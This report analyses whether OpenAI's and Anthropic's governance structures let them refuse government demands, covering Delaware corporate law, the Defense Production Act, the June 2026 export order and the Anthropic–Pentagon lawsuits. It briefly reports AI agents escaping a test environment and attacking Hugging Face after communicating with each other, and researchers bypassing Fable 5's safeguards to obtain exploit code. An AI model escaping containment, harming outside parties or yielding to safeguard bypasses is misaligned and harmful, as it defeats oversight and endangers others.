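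A government that wanted a formal right to appoint OpenAI's directors would therefore have to wait while both states looked at the change. But if the Foundation's directors just promised to appoint people the government liked, they might not have to notify anyone.

Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations". A state could learn early from these meetings that another government was pressuring OpenAI, but an attorney general could also use them to apply political pressure of his own.

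Finally, OpenAI had a year to ensure that one director besides Kolter served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement. The California memorandum refers to "one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. OpenAI instead chose a newcomer, who is probably more independent of the other directors.

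### Does "safety and security" cover weapons and surveillance?

OpenAI has not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers, according to Not For Private Gain. Neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public. Whether the committee could stop the company from building weapons or surveillance tools for a government therefore depends on how one reads a few published phrases.

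There is a reasonable case that it could. The rule about considering only the mission applies to all safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is broad. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong people is unsafe in the ordinary sense. The committee also oversees the deployment of models, and supplying a model to an army is a deployment.

On the other hand, the committee's task is to oversee "safety and security processes and practices", which sounds more like testing models and protecting them from misuse than choosing customers. A surveillance system that works as intended can still help a government watch its critics, but that is a civil liberties objection, which many people wouldn't call a safety issue. In 2025 Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such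 as lobbying. The rule might not cover the terms of a government contract either.

The public wording seems to apply more clearly to weapons than to surveillance. If a government wanted a model without its usual safeguards, the committee could reasonably treat supplying it as a release and halt it. If the government only wanted OpenAI to delete a restriction from its terms of use, the company could more easily argue that the change was a commercial matter for its own board.

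Even under the broad reading, the committee might not want to refuse the contract. Its members might take "security" to include national security, and the clause would then give them a reason to accept. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company had to adopt as part of the restructuring, includes a promise to stop competing with a rival project and help it instead if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and is about to reach AGI first. A government project could fit that description. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

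Whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon would be the best evidence of how the company interprets its commitments. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this.

### How well OpenAI has kept its commitments

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, often because outsiders could not check. It considered the other seven doubtful, partly met or not yet due. The table shows its ratings for the most relevant commitments.

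| Commitment | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | Several safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
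| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had requested delays |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff who work on oversight |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |
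| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Presumed compliant | No known change had required notice |

Kolter gave the strongest evidence that the committee has real power. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the committee can slow down a company in a hurry to sell its products. It has less bearing on whether the committee could resist a government. The public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

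The committee's lack of staff is a more serious problem. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own experts, the committee has to rely on information from the company it oversees, and it would struggle even more to judge a classified defence project.

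The coalition worried most about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating with each other as early as May. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

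Christiano joined the committee when he joined the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought others should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is difficult while the committee's contract and decisions are secret. The company also promised to publish a progress report on its mission at least once a year, but had not published the first one when the coalition wrote its review.

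On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blamed an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's office, names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses too.

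OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to in 2025 did not give the state the information it needed about the attack. A state would probably find it at least as hard to learn about secret federal demands.

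### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed paperwork for an initial public offering in June 2026, but now plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N stock, and the company could not weaken the Foundation's rights without its approval.

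Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the company's charter between the restructuring and September 2026. It wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. The coalition has reason to ask, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. Investors might pay more for shares in a company they could control, and almost all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares.

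A listing could also make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors. If new shares made up a tenth of the company afterwards, a 22.3% Foundation stake would shrink to about 20%. Holders of roughly 83% of the other shares could then remove a director the Foundation supported. That would still be hard to organise, especially if many of the new shareholders didn't vote.

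## What may a company's board lawfully refuse a government?

Directors appointed by a trust or a foundation have the same legal right to refuse a government as any other directors. A public benefit charter gives directors somewhat more freedom to refuse contract demands, but almost no additional freedom to refuse binding orders.

### Declining a customer

A conventional Delaware board already has wide freedom to turn customers away under the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors who make a business decision have informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would serve the company. A shareholder who sues has to disprove part of this, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. If the shareholder fails, the judge will overturn the decision only if it had no rational purpose.

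Under this rule, the board of a conventional AI developer could easily defend turning down a Pentagon contract. Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Retaliation could cost far more. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the Pentagon's designation and from the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models. But the rule would still protect a board that had weighed the danger of retaliation before refusing.

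Delaware's public benefit corporation provisions mostly change the reasons directors can give for their decisions. Section 362 of the state's corporation law sets out the balancing duty, and section 365 makes the board responsible for it. Under the law, a director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In practice, this is very close to the business judgment rule.

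Section 365 also protects directors' personal finances. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A PBC director who gets the balance wrong but has no conflict of interest is not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's charter says otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict.

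A conventional board has to be more careful about how it justifies a refusal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the directors of craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted a measure to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever gaining control and changing the site's community-minded culture. Chancellor William Chandler struck the measure down, holding that the directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise its value for stockholders. The case means that a conventional board is safer justifying a refusal to sell to the Pentagon by the risk to the company's reputation than by the directors' moral objections. It doesn't mean that the board must sell, because Chandler was examining a defence against a shareholder, which Delaware judges look at more closely than a decision to turn down a contract.

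A PBC's directors can write in their minutes that they are giving up money because a weapon would harm people. Their chief executive can also say so in public without giving a shareholder evidence for a lawsuit. The benefit is real but modest, since a well-advised conventional board could usually reach the same decision and describe it differently.

The PBC form makes a bigger difference when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He says the offer was so high that the directors' duties would have forced them to accept it even if they had thought Musk unfit to run a public forum. A PBC's board could have weighed its doubts about Musk against the price. The same freedom could help an AI developer reject a buyer who planned to give a government everything it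 asked for.

These protections apply equally to a board that gives in to the government. If Anthropic's directors dropped the company's limits on surveillance to avoid retaliation, a judge would almost certainly accept their decision, provided they had informed themselves and had no personal stake in it.

### Who can sue over the balance

Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company, alone or as a group. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of the company would cost more than $20 billion. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders still need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at its restructuring.

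A shareholder could use this right against a board that refused a government or one that gave in. Either way, the plaintiff would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, so the suit would be hard to win, even though it would cost little to start. A human rights group that objected to a surveillance contract could buy enough Anthropic shares to qualify, but in most such suits it would also need to have owned shares when the board made the decision.

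Shareholders may not know enough to sue. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and standards for that report. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that the law requires no independent audit. A board could probably leave a classified contract out of its report.

### Why a charter gives no exemption from an order

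Delaware allows people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and its judges treat directors who knowingly make a company break the law as disloyal, even if the violation was profitable. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), where shareholders accused the company's directors of tolerating safety violations before an explosion that killed 29 miners. Directors who broke the law for the good of humanity would face the same objection. The company could not exempt them from damages either, because Delaware forbids such exemptions for knowing violations.

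The word "knowing" leaves directors some room to refuse. If a company's lawyers conclude that an order exceeds the government's authority, directors who disobey it may honestly believe that they are breaking no law. But if a court later upholds the order, the company will owe whatever penalties have built up in the meantime, so most companies obey an order while they challenge it in court.

Going to court is the strongest lawful response. A PBC charter helps slightly, because directors can justify an expensive lawsuit by its benefit to the public as well as by what the company might recover. A trust or foundation can also keep directors in office if other shareholders want them to settle.

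A company can also do exactly what an order requires and nothing more, though a court may penalize it for taking this too far. In 2013 Ladar Levison, who owned the encrypted email service Lavabit, responded to an order for his encryption keys by printing them in tiny type. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, and he then closed the service.

Publicity may win the company support from customers, legislators and other companies, but some national security laws forbid it. Finally, directors and officers can resign to avoid taking part, but the order still binds the company and their replacements.

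### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act is probably the most powerful source of binding orders for an AI developer. The Trump administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act against Anthropic by the end of February 2026, according to Lawfare. Congress must renew the act periodically, and the extension then in force ran to September 2026, so any use after that depends on another renewal.

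In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in the part of the act that the Pentagon probably had in mind. One lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, and an AI developer subject to it would have to process the government's requests first, on the same model everyone else uses.

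The act also lets the president make a company accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Governments have barely used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

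If the government ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the contract terms that forbid autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product, since the model would be identical. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude to no one without those terms, so this would be a new product. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. He cites Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the act, who considers neither side's case a "slam dunk".

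A company's sales practice would probably do more than its charter to help it lawfully refuse a government. If the company imposes the same limits on every customer, those limits look like regularly established terms. But if it waives them for some, the government can ask why it doesn't qualify for a waiver too.

An order to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused such uses would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, and some federal agencies already believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily produce. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, thinks Congress would have had to authorise that more clearly. The Supreme Court has lately been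 sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague statutes, and it struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. The government might be compelling a developer to express values it rejects, if choices about training are like an editor's choices about what to publish. Courts haven't settled whether they are. A published mission could make a company's objection more believable, but a conventional developer would have the same constitutional right.

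An expert quoted in Courthouse News says that no government has ever used the act to compel a product that its maker considers unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Ignoring such an order would still be a serious risk for a company, because the act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects that Anthropic would obey under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. He also points out that the threat alone may change a company's behaviour.

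### The export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic did receive a binding order a few months later, from a different department and under different laws. On 9 June 2026, the company had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

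The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. In his letter, he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

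The order was about foreigners, but the developer could not verify its users' nationality, so it could not cut off foreigners alone and Americans lost access too. With a way to verify nationality, it might have kept most of its domestic business running while it argued with the government.

Lutnick acted after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main business partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic obeyed, but argued on 12 June that such a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model already available to hundreds of millions of people.

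The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A related regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used these provisions before to require a licence for every foreign person.

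It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Claude over the internet sends prompts and receives answers but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

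Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's most likely reply, that access to a model might gradually give the technology away. Rivals can ask a strong model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a process called distillation. But existing rules let companies give compiled software to foreign nationals in the United States, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. It would be odd to treat access to a model more strictly because someone might laboriously copy it.

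Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic negotiated. The lawsuit that both analyses mention came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and argued on 23 June that the department had exceeded its authority. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what legal authority he had and what criteria he would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

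On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

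The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the security commitments as given in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. If so, the government used an order about foreign nationals to obtain cooperation that export law did not require. Anthropic says some of the commitments continued work it was already doing, so it may have given up less than it seems. Still, the negotiations were where the company had a choice, since it could have sued instead of agreeing.

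Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions its board or the Trust, so the public cannot tell whether the directors approved the terms or whether the trustees had a say. The trustees could do little on the first evening, when management had to comply immediately, but they had more than two weeks to influence the terms on which the models came back.

A board devoted to the mission might not have fought the restrictions. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its complaint was about the process. Directors could have sued to defend that principle, or cooperated because they wanted the government to test powerful models. Anthropic now warns investors that similar restrictions could return.

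### Companies that went to court

Companies without a public benefit charter have fought binding government orders. Their success depended mostly on whether Congress had given the government the power it claimed.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most US steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled for the companies by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions.

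Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. Truman had relied on his own constitutional powers to seize the steel mills. A modern order under the Defense Production Act or the export laws is based on a statute, so an AI developer would have to show that the statute doesn't authorise the order, which is harder than what the steel companies had to show.

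Yahoo lost its challenge to government surveillance orders because the courts found the orders lawful. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007, which let the government order communications companies to help monitor people abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo refused to comply that November, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The government took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and won in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, but the court would not suspend the order during the appeal, and the government threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

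Yahoo's resistance delayed its compliance by about six months, but its users didn't know it had resisted. The government kept the company's name secret until 2013 and released most of the court papers only in 2014. If an AI developer fought a similar order, its trustees or foundation directors might not be allowed to know, in which case they could hardly support the refusal.

Apple was able to fight in public. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed the order in an open letter the same day, and the company asked the judge to withdraw the order. On 29 February a magistrate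 judge in New York rejected a similar request over a different iPhone. Rozenshtein recounts that the judge wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

The California case ended without a ruling on Apple's objections. The government withdrew its request on 28 March because someone else had unlocked the phone. Apple could wait because it kept selling iPhones throughout the dispute, and the delay mainly slowed the FBI. In June 2026 delay hurt Anthropic, because its newest models stayed offline while the order was in force.

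## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic kept its two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the government cut the company off. Anthropic won one lawsuit over this and lost another, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public anyway. An AI developer can therefore refuse a contract demand and survive. It is much less clear that Anthropic's trust or charter helped, because the chief executive wanted to refuse, and the trustees had not yet chosen a majority of the board.

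### A contract with two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

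The Pentagon had looser terms of use than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a later Anthropic court filing. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

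Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have prevented what worried him. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

One attempt at compromise later counted against Anthropic. Michael recalled the company's leaders saying in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In a memo justifying the supply-chain-risk designation, he described Anthropic as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

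On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule. Amodei argued his case publicly in a long essay that month, which called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and again in an interview with The New York Times on 12 February.

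### The ultimatum and the designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

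Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs began cutting off access.

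The formal decisions came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page memo 2 March, Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received two notices on 4 March, each under a different statute. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's claim two days earlier that the company was an unacceptable threat.

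### Two statutes and two courts

One designation relied on section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, which grew out of a 2010 law against tampering with military computer systems. The other relied on section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges to designations under the 2018 law must go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company filed both cases on 9 March.

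The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed this designation on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that decision too.

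| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other actions under review | The president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
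| Court's view of the motive | Punishing public criticism | Responding to a refused contract term |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that a company enforcing openly stated contract terms in good faith does not fit that description.

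The government had also abandoned its main technical argument. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" and suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

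Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings went further than the statute allowed. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private.

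Lin concluded, largely from the timing, that the government would not have acted as it did if the argument had stayed private. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and officials had praised Claude during that time. Nobody in the government's record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the announcements came the day after Amodei's statement. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

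According to MeriTalk, the judge left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, so Anthropic gained no right to government business. She also rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit, a majority of Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The majority decided that this training manipulates the model's design and operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but calling the manipulation a "certainty".

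The ruling need not conflict with Lin's finding that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, because Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might do next. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he reasoned that the company was "willing and able" to enforce contract limits through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. The facts in Lin's judgment partly address this concern, because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before they deploy it and would have a chance to notice new refusals.

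The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

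The other incident was a conversation in which, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin noted that the government's record did not show what concerned the executive. She added that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas thought the dispute still left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Unresolved doubt matters more under a statute about risk when the government doesn't have to show bad intent.

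Section 4713 also requires the government to find that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The judges doubted that the designation had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the designation. They also allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the judges justified the urgency partly by the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

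The different wording of the two statutes explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

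Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, he threatened the designation if Anthropic didn't accept his terms. But the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude no matter what contract it signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have been enough to avoid punishment. Hegseth may well have wanted both the contract term and a public punishment. Lin was also reviewing the social media posts as government actions, and they contain the clearest evidence of anger at the company's views.

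### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation because the law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and a broader reading would leave those terms with little to add. Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, she wrote, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

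On the wording alone, her reading seems more natural than the majority's, but the list also includes "extract data", which someone could do without malice.

The consequences worry other suppliers. The lawyers in the National Law Review point out that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also "deny" the government the use of a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the ruling troubling. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a conventional company could face the same designation as one with a public mission.

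In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. According to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

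Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Axios reported in August that the government was likely to appeal in the California case. A later National Law Review article described Lin's permanent injunction in that case as still in place, with no further action.

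### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million, or $100 million a year, and government agencies provide less than 1% of the company's revenue.

Anthropic had much more to lose from customers who also work for the government. It told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

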